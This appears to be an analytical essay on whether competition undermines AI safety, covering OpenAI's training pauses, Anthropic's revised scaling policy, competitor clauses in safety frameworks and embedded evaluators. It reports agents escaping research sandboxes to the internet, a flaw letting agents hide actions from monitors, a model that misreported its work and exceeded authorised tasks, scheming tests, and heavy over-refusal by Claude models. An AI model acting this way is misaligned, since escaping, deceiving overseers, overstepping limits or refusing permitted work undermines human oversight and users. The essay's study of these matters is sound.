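A second pause began in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

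The September pause therefore did more than improve appearances. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluation group, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this.

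#### What explains OpenAI's pauses

Each pause followed an incident, and the timing suggests that the incident was the most likely trigger. The company stopped only after an agent had escaped, and it might have found the same flaws months earlier if it had stopped to look for them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even while the model is still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its next model, Astra, and would slow down work on it as the framework required. OpenAI had written the rule the year before, so this is some evidence that a developer will keep to a precaution even when it slows its work. However, the framework also lets OpenAI's leadership reject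 its safety group's recommendations, and a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a commitment to pause.

OpenAI also had legal and reputational reasons to pause. Florida's attorney general had been suing it since June, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for the end of September. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have a claim against it. Nobody outside the company can say how much each motive influenced the decision. A similar developer that faced no lawsuit or publicised incident might not have paused.

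Neither pause shows that a developer will give up its position for safety. The pauses lasted only two weeks and 11 days, while open-weight models trail the leading closed models by four to eight months. OpenAI also kept selling. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the second half of September, while training of its most capable models was paused.

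#### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks testers had authorised without asking them first. It was also better at finishing difficult jobs. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and getting it to push through obstacles.

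Withholding a finished model looks more like plain caution than the pauses do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that OpenAI treats the decision as separate from the incident that led to the September pause.

But commercial self-interest could also explain the decision. A business that pays for an agent to work unsupervised doesn't want the agent to lie about its work or use services without permission. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it gave up an upgrade rather than its place in the market. It plans to keep refining the underlying model for later versions. The decision would be stronger evidence of restraint if the danger had been one that customers wouldn't notice or mind.

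#### Meta's delay

Meta delayed Muse by several months, then hurried to fix the last flaws. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Muse as a model, but Meta seems to have held back the assistant. UDN's *內部反應兩極…Meta推AI助理Muse 他揪安全漏洞*, which carries a Reuters story, reports Shah's account that Meta postponed the assistant in April to strengthen its security. Meta released the model Muse Spark that same month, so it kept advancing its models while it worked on the assistant.

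No public incident forced the delay, which makes it better evidence of caution than OpenAI's pauses. Concerns about liability and reputation could also plausibly explain it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that companies face serious legal and financial consequences if their models cause harm, and that users will abandon AI that doesn't act as they intend. The delay was long but the final fixes were rushed, so a company can respond to pressure to be careful and pressure to release quickly on the same product.

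### Evidence from older industries

Economists have studied competition and safety for longer in other industries, with mixed results. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more of the vehicles they tested. These stations were also more likely to lose a customer after failing that customer's vehicle. Drivers want to pass, and those who use a strict station may be able to find a more lenient one nearby.

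This is a correlation, and areas with many testing stations could differ in other ways, such as the condition of the cars. But stations lose customers after failing their cars, which fits the explanation that competition rewards leniency. Customers switching between AI models is a close parallel.

Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that relied on market revenue. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those that regulated utilities kept, which removes any trend that affected both groups equally. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. The reactors also ran more efficiently, and Hausman concluded that safety and efficiency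 seemed to go together.

The new owners had an obvious commercial reason to prevent faults, because a reactor that is shut down has no electricity to sell and starts losing them money straight away. They also answered to the same federal safety regulator as the old owners. The study therefore shows the effect of competition under strict, common regulation, which frontier AI developers mostly lack. It also provides little evidence about meltdowns, the worst case, because they are too rare to show up in a comparison of this kind.

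### When competition rewards safety

The two studies fit an older account of product safety that Askell and colleagues apply to AI. Competition encourages a company to make a product safer if buyers can tell how safe it is and bear enough of the harm to care. Buyers then pay more for the safer product or avoid the dangerous one. Drivers at an emissions station want their cars to pass, but the pollution mostly harms other people. The owner of a nuclear reactor sees its faults at once and pays for many of them.

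Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by getting to market first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They think AI companies have weaker incentives. A company that wants to be careful may still find that a safeguard costs more than it brings in. As an example, they cite Microsoft's call for regulation of facial recognition, which customers can use to violate other people's privacy. But they say the advantage of being first may turn out to be small in AI, because a follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Companies would then have less reason to cut corners for speed.

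Some AI failures meet both conditions. If an agent deletes its user's files or lies about having finished a job, the user will probably find out and may switch to another company. Zuckerberg's argument about trust is strongest for failures like these, as is the similar view of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that market pressure will hold companies accountable.

Muse suggests that the pressure can act slowly even when the harm falls on users. People downloaded it more than 10 million times within a few months of its launch, while Meta employees were complaining to one another about possible leaks. Users could not see those complaints, or the flaws that engineers had patched in a hurry before the launch. Some may leave as they learn more, but by then Muse will have had access to their messages.

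Catastrophic risks meet neither condition well. A customer can't judge from using a chatbot whether its developer has secured its test environments, or whether the model would help someone else make a pathogen. The victims also don't have to be customers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Liability could still make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company owns. A disaster that does ten times that much damage costs its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts it.

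## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

If customers and courts give a developer little reason to prevent a catastrophe, a lot depends on the precautions it takes voluntarily. Some developers' safety frameworks let them lower a safeguard, or decline to add one, if a competitor with a similar model is less careful. This follows from the argument about total risk, since a safeguard that rivals don't share may do little to make the world safer.

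### Risk compared with what

A model's absolute risk is all the risk it poses. Its marginal risk is how much risk it adds compared with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result a lot. GovAI lists several possible baselines, including human performance on the same task, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

Suppose the annual chance of a large biological attack would be 1% without AI, 2% if one capable and poorly protected model existed, and 2.1% if two did. A company about to release such a model could compare the risk with a world without AI and report that its model adds 1 percentage point. If a competitor had already released a similar model, the company could report adding only 0.1 points. The competitor could then do the same by counting the company's model as part of the existing risk. Each company would report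 adding 0.1 points, although their models together had added 1.1.

GovAI thinks measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, because people can compare two models even when nobody can estimate the absolute risk of either. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But companies in other industries rarely use a competitor as the baseline. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest precedent is virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

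### What the frameworks allow

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and GovAI found that at least six of them referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table compares three of the six as they stood then. Anthropic has since replaced its clause about competitors.

| Developer and version | When the clause applies | What the developer may do | Conditions |
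|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival has passed, or will soon pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Lower the safeguards it requires of itself | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has a model of "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires in that area | No meaningful increase in overall risk, a public announcement, and safeguards that remain more protective than the rival's, with evidence to prove it |
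| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Adjust its recommended level of security | None in the clause |

OpenAI set itself the most conditions for relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival. Anthropic could relax its own before a rival had crossed any threshold, and didn't promise to stay ahead of that rival on safety. Google DeepMind wrote that some of its measures would reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations gave similar protection. In February 2025 it had also said that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September.

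The other three companies were vaguer. Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon compared its models with publicly available research and tools. Meta defined a model as "critical" if a particular disaster would not occur without it. Read literally, this definition might leave two equally dangerous models from different companies below the threshold, because neither would be essential.

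Anthropic adopted its clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind the first version of its clause in February 2025, and OpenAI its own in April. The dates don't prove copying, but if developers imitate one another's safeguards, they may imitate one another's exceptions too. European rules don't clearly forbid such clauses. The EU's code of practice appears to let companies compare their security with that of open-weight models, and GovAI finds it unclear whether the same applies to other safeguards.

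### Three judgements about a rival

Before a company uses a clause like these, it has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and how weakening its own safeguards would affect total risk. GovAI notes that the frameworks don't explain how companies would make these judgements.

Companies struggle to assess the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had worked out whether the model required them. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, November 2026) examines how Anthropic assessed the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had not identified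 any model as crossing. METR had extensive private data for this review, whereas a competitor has to rely on press releases and model cards, which may exaggerate a model's capabilities. If it overestimates a rival's model, it may lower its safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist yet.

A rival's safeguards may be even harder to judge than its capabilities. Companies keep some protections secret, and testing a model doesn't reveal every precaution its developer took before release. Two developers may also get equally good results by different methods. CAISI and F5 reached different conclusions about how well GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks, even though its weights are public.

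An open-weight model is the easiest case, since anyone can test it and remove its safeguards. But open-weight models come out months after the closed models they match, so a developer can rarely use them to justify weak safeguards on a new frontier model. The developer might be able to use them to justify relaxing the model's safeguards some months after its release.

The effect on total risk is partly a matter of interpretation, because Anthropic wrote of a "small" increase and OpenAI of a "meaningful" one, and neither gave a figure. It also depends on the type of harm. If attackers can easily switch models, a company might be right that its refusals no longer prevent much misuse, but it could still cause many more accidents by relaxing other safeguards.

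A company has to get all three judgements right. If it had an 80% chance of being right about each, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would get all three right only about 51% of the time. The mistakes are probably related, because the company saves time and money if it concludes that its rival is capable and careless and that relaxing its own safeguards would do no harm.

### How standards fall

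When developers base their safety commitments on what competitors do, the least responsible developer can set the standard for the whole industry. GovAI warns that one defector could lead many others to lower their safeguards at about the same time, because none of them wants to carry a burden that the defector has avoided.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards. Suppose five developers' safeguards score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 20 out of 100, and all five follow OpenAI's rule. The developer at 20 has no weaker rival to justify a reduction, so the lowest score can't fall, but the other four could drop to just above 20. That would make little difference to a skilled attacker, who was already using the worst-protected model, but it would cause many more accidents among the other four developers' users. OpenAI's separate condition that overall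 risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent such a drop if the company applies it properly.

The rule also depends on accurate judgements. Suppose two developers score 80 and 70, and each underestimates the other by 10 points. The first thinks its rival is at 60 and drops to 61. The second then thinks the first is at 51 and drops to 52. Each still believes it is the more careful one, and they could continue until neither had any safeguards left.

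Standards can also fall through many small changes, without a defector. Suppose five developers each have a 1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 4.9%. If one relaxes a safeguard and its risk rises to 1.5%, the combined risk rises by less than half a percentage point, which its managers might reasonably call small. If every developer makes four such changes, each one's risk reaches 3% and the combined risk reaches 14.1%. None of the twenty decisions added more than half a point, but together they almost tripled the combined risk. GovAI calls this the "boiling frog" dynamic and thinks it is especially plausible if no regulator monitors the combined risk.

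A court might not accept the excuse. In GovAI's example of the worker exposed at five asbestos mines, courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine's owner liable, without the usual proof that the harm would not have happened but for that owner's conduct. A company that had recognised a danger, adopted a safeguard and later weakened it would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. GovAI hasn't done a full legal analysis, though.

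### From a promise to pause to a plan

Anthropic's policy originally made much less allowance for rivals' behavior. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. This implied that if Anthropic's models became capable of such harm before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to pause, whatever its rivals were doing.

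The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with government authorities. The October 2024 clause was much broader. It didn't require a rival to be a bad actor about to cause a catastrophe, and it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards without consulting anyone.

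In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to make its own models acceptably safe regardless of whether other developers did the same. Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

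The policy now has two lists. The first contains what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the second contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second list unilaterally.

Anthropic's own commitments are close to its industry-wide standards for less severe dangers and further from them for severe ones. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company expects to meet the industry-wide standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind, the standard probably includes security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, which Anthropic doesn't promise to reach. For AI that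 automates research, the company expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but doesn't guarantee how safe its systems will be. Its promises are therefore weakest where a failure would do the most damage, although the safeguards for those dangers are also the most burdensome for one developer to adopt alone.

The new policy is firmer in one respect than the clause it replaced. The old clause let Anthropic lower its required safeguards when a rival was careless. In the new policy, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and it makes no exception for when a rival is careless.

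The policy also includes rules for arguments about marginal risk. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, explain the benefits of continuing and list what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major reason for the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve. These rules address some of GovAI's complaints about secrecy, but they don't include OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival.

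### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Anthropic made three promises that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if AI progress became twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation. One year would then bring two years' progress, so if a normal year's progress is equivalent to having 9 times as much computing power, that year's progress would be equivalent to having 81 times as much (9 × 9).

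| Situation | What the evidence must show | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
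| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation premises 2 and 3 describe. They also don't require a delay when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

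This reverses the burden of proof. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it found a rival that justified lowering them. Now it has to delay only if it finds good evidence that rivals are either far behind or careful, so uncertainty about rivals, which used to favour caution, favours going ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic wouldn't stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The policy is looser than that, because it doesn't require the competitor to have released anything.

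In November 2026 the first situation in the table became a practical question. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the research threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. So Anthropic may well soon have a highly capable model. But the promise to delay would apply only if no competitor were close, and leading closed developers have often been weeks or a couple of months apart. Anthropic may also change these terms again, since UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that it was considering an update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of new models.

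### The dispute over the dropped promise

Some people had made important decisions on the assumption that Anthropic would keep its original promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people relied on, and that this makes future trust and coordination harder, both among developers and between developers and governments. He credits the company for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep the promises. He also reports that many people now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

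The second part of thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Thezvi would expect Anthropic to follow its own recommendations for the industry at least while it is ahead, and he agrees with the commentator Peter Wildeford that if it doesn't, voluntary self-governance will have failed. On paper, Anthropic does promise something close to this for highly capable models, but only while it believes its lead is significant.

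Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, advocated for the change. According to thezvi, he thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Experience supports part of this view. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier research threshold (Anthropic, 2026). A company that promises to stop at a threshold it can't identify may end up arguing about definitions instead of improving its safeguards.

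Public goals have also produced some results. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aimed to have an automated system that could match the combined efforts of everyone in its reward programme for outside testers at finding ways past its biological and chemical safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October 2026. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success, and meeting it didn't require the company to give up a model or a market. The promise to pause was valuable because it applied when pausing would set the company back, and a company can easily postpone a public goal in that situation.

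In 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, GovAI assessed safety commitments that depend on what competitors do. It found the companies' reasoning intuitive and accepted that marginal risk has valid uses in AI, but thought that comparing safeguards with a competitor's needed more analysis and public discussion before anyone treated it as best practice. Anthropic's new disclosure rules partly address this concern, though only Anthropic decides when it is relying on such a comparison.

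### Whether pausing alone makes the world less safe

The formula for total risk gives a way to check Anthropic's central argument. Let p be the annual risk from the careful developer's systems and q the combined annual risk from its rivals. If the careful developer pauses, suppose that its own risk disappears and its rivals' combined risk changes to q′. With independent risks, total risk is p + q − pq before the pause and q′ during it. So pausing makes the world less safe only if:

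q′ − q > p(1 − q)

Suppose the careful developer has a 1% risk and four rivals have 5% each, so that the rivals' combined risk, q, is 18.5%. The pause backfires if it raises q by more than about 0.8 percentage points, which would happen if each rival's risk rose only from 5% to just over 5.2%. Rivals' risk could rise this much if they had relied on the careful developer's safety research, or had kept certain safeguards only because a leading competitor had them. A pause could also make rivals safer by reducing the pressure to race, in which case it would lower total risk.

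Formal models of AI races don't show which effect is larger, partly because they leave out most of what Anthropic fears losing, such as safety research that rivals could use. Anthropic claims only that a lone pause *could* make the world less safe, which is correct. Dropping the promise to pause for this reason is harder to justify, because the bad outcome would have to be reasonably likely and a narrower promise would have to be inadequate.

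A developer that stopped training for several years would fall far behind, and its safety research might no longer apply to the most capable models. But one that stopped for six weeks would keep its current models and its researchers, who could spend more time on safety. Anthropic could have kept a firm promise to make short pauses and dropped only its promise to make open-ended ones.

Anthropic then paused on its own. On 30 November 2026, it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carries a CNN report. It also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, though smaller-scale research continued. It used the time to transfer technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. Amodei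 said that no security or safety risk had prompted the six-week delay and that the company would extend it if security had not improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

None of the promises in the table clearly required this delay. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate, and it did so at what Amodei called a costly moment. This counts against the prediction that the company would do nothing to disturb its business. It also suggests that Anthropic didn't expect a short pause to make the world less safe, even though it had no assurance that its rivals would stop. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors didn't seem to mind. But one day's share price doesn't show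 what a long pause would cost, and nobody outside Anthropic could have made it keep to this one.

#### Whether the argument excuses everyone

The formula gives some developers a stronger case than others for saying that pausing would leave the race to less careful people, though any developer could say it. A developer with a 5% risk, competing with four others at 5%, removes about 4 percentage points of total risk by pausing. The pause would backfire only if each rival's risk rose from 5% to about 6.2%. The more dangerous a developer is, the more good it must do by staying in the race to justify not pausing, and a developer that publishes little safety research and sets no example does almost no good of this kind.

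But each developer estimates its own p, and several may believe they are the safest, as in Tan's model. A careless developer that believed it was careful would find the argument just as convincing as a careful one would. Anthropic's policy leaves the decisive judgement to Anthropic. Outside reviews such as METR's make that judgement easier to challenge, but the reviewers have no power to stop anything.

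Even accurate estimates wouldn't solve the problem if every developer adopted a policy like Anthropic's. Each would promise to match competitors that could show their models were safe. They would all have to meet a high standard if they all produced convincing evidence, but if each waited for the others to go first, none would have to delay, even though they might all prefer that everyone did. Anthropic hopes that developers will invest in evidence their rivals can check. But a single close competitor that refuses to provide any would release all the others from the promise.

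## How a careful developer can change what others do

Some of Anthropic's promises depend on how careful its competitors are. But a careful developer may be able to make its competitors more careful, and if it can, premise 3 is wrong.

A careful developer wouldn't have to change its rivals much to reduce the total risk. In the earlier example of five developers with a 5% annual risk each, total risk fell from 22.6% to 19.4% when one of them cut its own risk to 1%. If that developer's example then leads the other four to cut theirs to 4%, the total falls to 15.9%. With these illustrative figures, a small improvement by four rivals reduces total risk slightly more than a large improvement by one developer. The rivals don't have to share the careful developer's values either, as long as it makes lowering their risk in their interest.

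### Four channels of influence

A careful developer can influence rivals by showing that a safeguard is affordable, which makes it harder for them to claim that it would ruin them. But a demonstration can also discourage rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, stressed how much effort its existing protections had taken. It reports that he also said the strictest level of security against theft isn't possible yet.

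A careful developer can also share its methods and its knowledge of threats. A rival has little reason to refuse a free test, or a training method that makes its own product more reliable. Shared evidence could matter even more, because a convincing experiment showing that ordinary training makes models deceive their developers would worry every company that trains models that way. OpenAI has published work of this kind with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming (secretly working against their developers). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists a test of training methods meant to prevent scheming, and evidence that some models increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

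Secrecy limits how much a careful developer can influence others by sharing evidence of danger, because that evidence can also help rivals build more capable models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

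Customers and employees can press a company to match a careful competitor. Customers mostly care about safeguards that protect themselves, whereas employees can see dangers to outsiders and are hard to replace. But an employer can resist pressure from its staff. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them think OpenAI dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, they will put less pressure on OpenAI, whatever a competitor does.

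Finally, legislators can turn a careful developer's practice into a legal requirement, which can apply even to a developer that ignores its critics, its staff and its competitors' research. But legislators who start from a company's own document may require little more than that company was willing to write down.

### Telling influence from coincidence

If a rival adopts a safeguard after a careful developer does, the developer's example may not be the reason. Both companies could be responding to the same accident, lawsuit or government request.

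Timing helps separate these explanations. Influence is more likely if the rival had no similar plan and acts soon after the careful developer, before any law or scandal that would explain the change. The burden on the rival matters too, since a company might copy an easy safeguard for appearances but is unlikely to give up months of work or expose its secrets for that reason alone. Adoption by the least careful developers would be especially good evidence of influence, because companies that already think alike may choose the same safeguard independently.

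Rivals are also probably following the careful developer if they abandon a safeguard soon after it does, though this kind of influence makes the world less safe. Records of how a rival reached its decision would be better evidence than any of this, but companies rarely publish them.

### How safety frameworks spread

The best example of influence is the safety framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. By March 2026 Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and they say many of these used Anthropic's as a model. They add that the frameworks became a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

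The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced the first companies to follow it. Later companies had another reason to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would do so, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, the month of the next summit. Still, governments could ask for frameworks partly because a few companies had already shown what one looked like. Anthropic's influence on European law is narrower, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any framework existed. The frameworks could only have shaped later details, such as the code of practice on how to comply.

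The table compares how far four parts of Anthropic's earlier policy spread.

| Part of the policy | What other developers did | What Anthropic did in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A published document | 11 companies adopted one | Kept it and added regular risk reports and a list of safety goals |
| Capability thresholds | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, wrote their own | Kept some and redefined others |
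| Security against theft by states | Google DeepMind recommends security levels, but may adjust them if similar public models have weaker security | Moved it to a list of recommendations for the whole industry |
| A promise to pause | OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level | Dropped it |

Companies mostly copied the parts that were easy to adopt. A few employees can write a document and choose thresholds, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service or stopping work could make a company fall behind its competitors. Anthropic gave up its promises on both before such promises had become normal in the industry. This pattern fits premise 3 fairly well. The main exception is OpenAI's rule on "Critical" models, which slowed its work on Astra.

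The frameworks were also weak or missing among the least careful developers. xAI's framework earned a D in the *AI Safety Index*, and the three Chinese companies in the index had none. Publishing a framework takes little effort, but once companies have said publicly which capabilities require which safeguards, a legislature can require them to put those safeguards in place.

### When competitors test each other's models

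In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models were so cautious in one test of factual accuracy that they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions.

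The exercise shows that direct competitors can look for each other's mistakes and publish what they find. It is weaker evidence that either company changed what the other did, because they acted together. Less careful developers did not take part, and the two companies gave up little, since customers were already using most of the models. Better evidence of influence would be a company delaying or retraining a model because of a rival's findings.

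METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text the models produce as they reason. Meta's participation is encouraging, given its D+ in the safety index. But METR ran the pilot, so Meta may have joined because of an independent organisation's efforts rather than a careful developer's example.

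### The pledge to let evaluators in

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made that day to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. No law required OpenAI to follow, so the timing strongly suggests influence. But OpenAI had already set out its approach to outside testing ten months earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), and had then taken part in METR's pilot. Altman's promise was new mainly in how much access it offered.

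Carrying out the promise took longer. Ten days after making it, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the organisations' own announcements with the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and with *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026).

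| Assessor | What it will do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people will spend four months checking whether models secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to, and must confirm what employees tell them before they publish it, unless they can establish it independently |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
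| Transluce | Spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

This is less than Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the employees OpenAI fired, calls the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to quietly walk back. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind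 of assessment and that it expects to deepen access over time.

The assessors still get a lot that outsiders normally don't. Transluce will examine at least one unreleased model and many records of earlier training and tests, without taking payment from OpenAI. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A board committee of OpenAI's parent foundation will also receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of the pledge than a six-week pilot.

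By its own account, Anthropic has gone further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it reported that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Rivals that copy the Accenture arrangement may also take on its conflict of interest.

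Anthropic's example probably explains much of OpenAI's promise, but why OpenAI followed through is less clear. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the assessments to the White House Accord, a voluntary September agreement in which six companies promised independent checks. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge. California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

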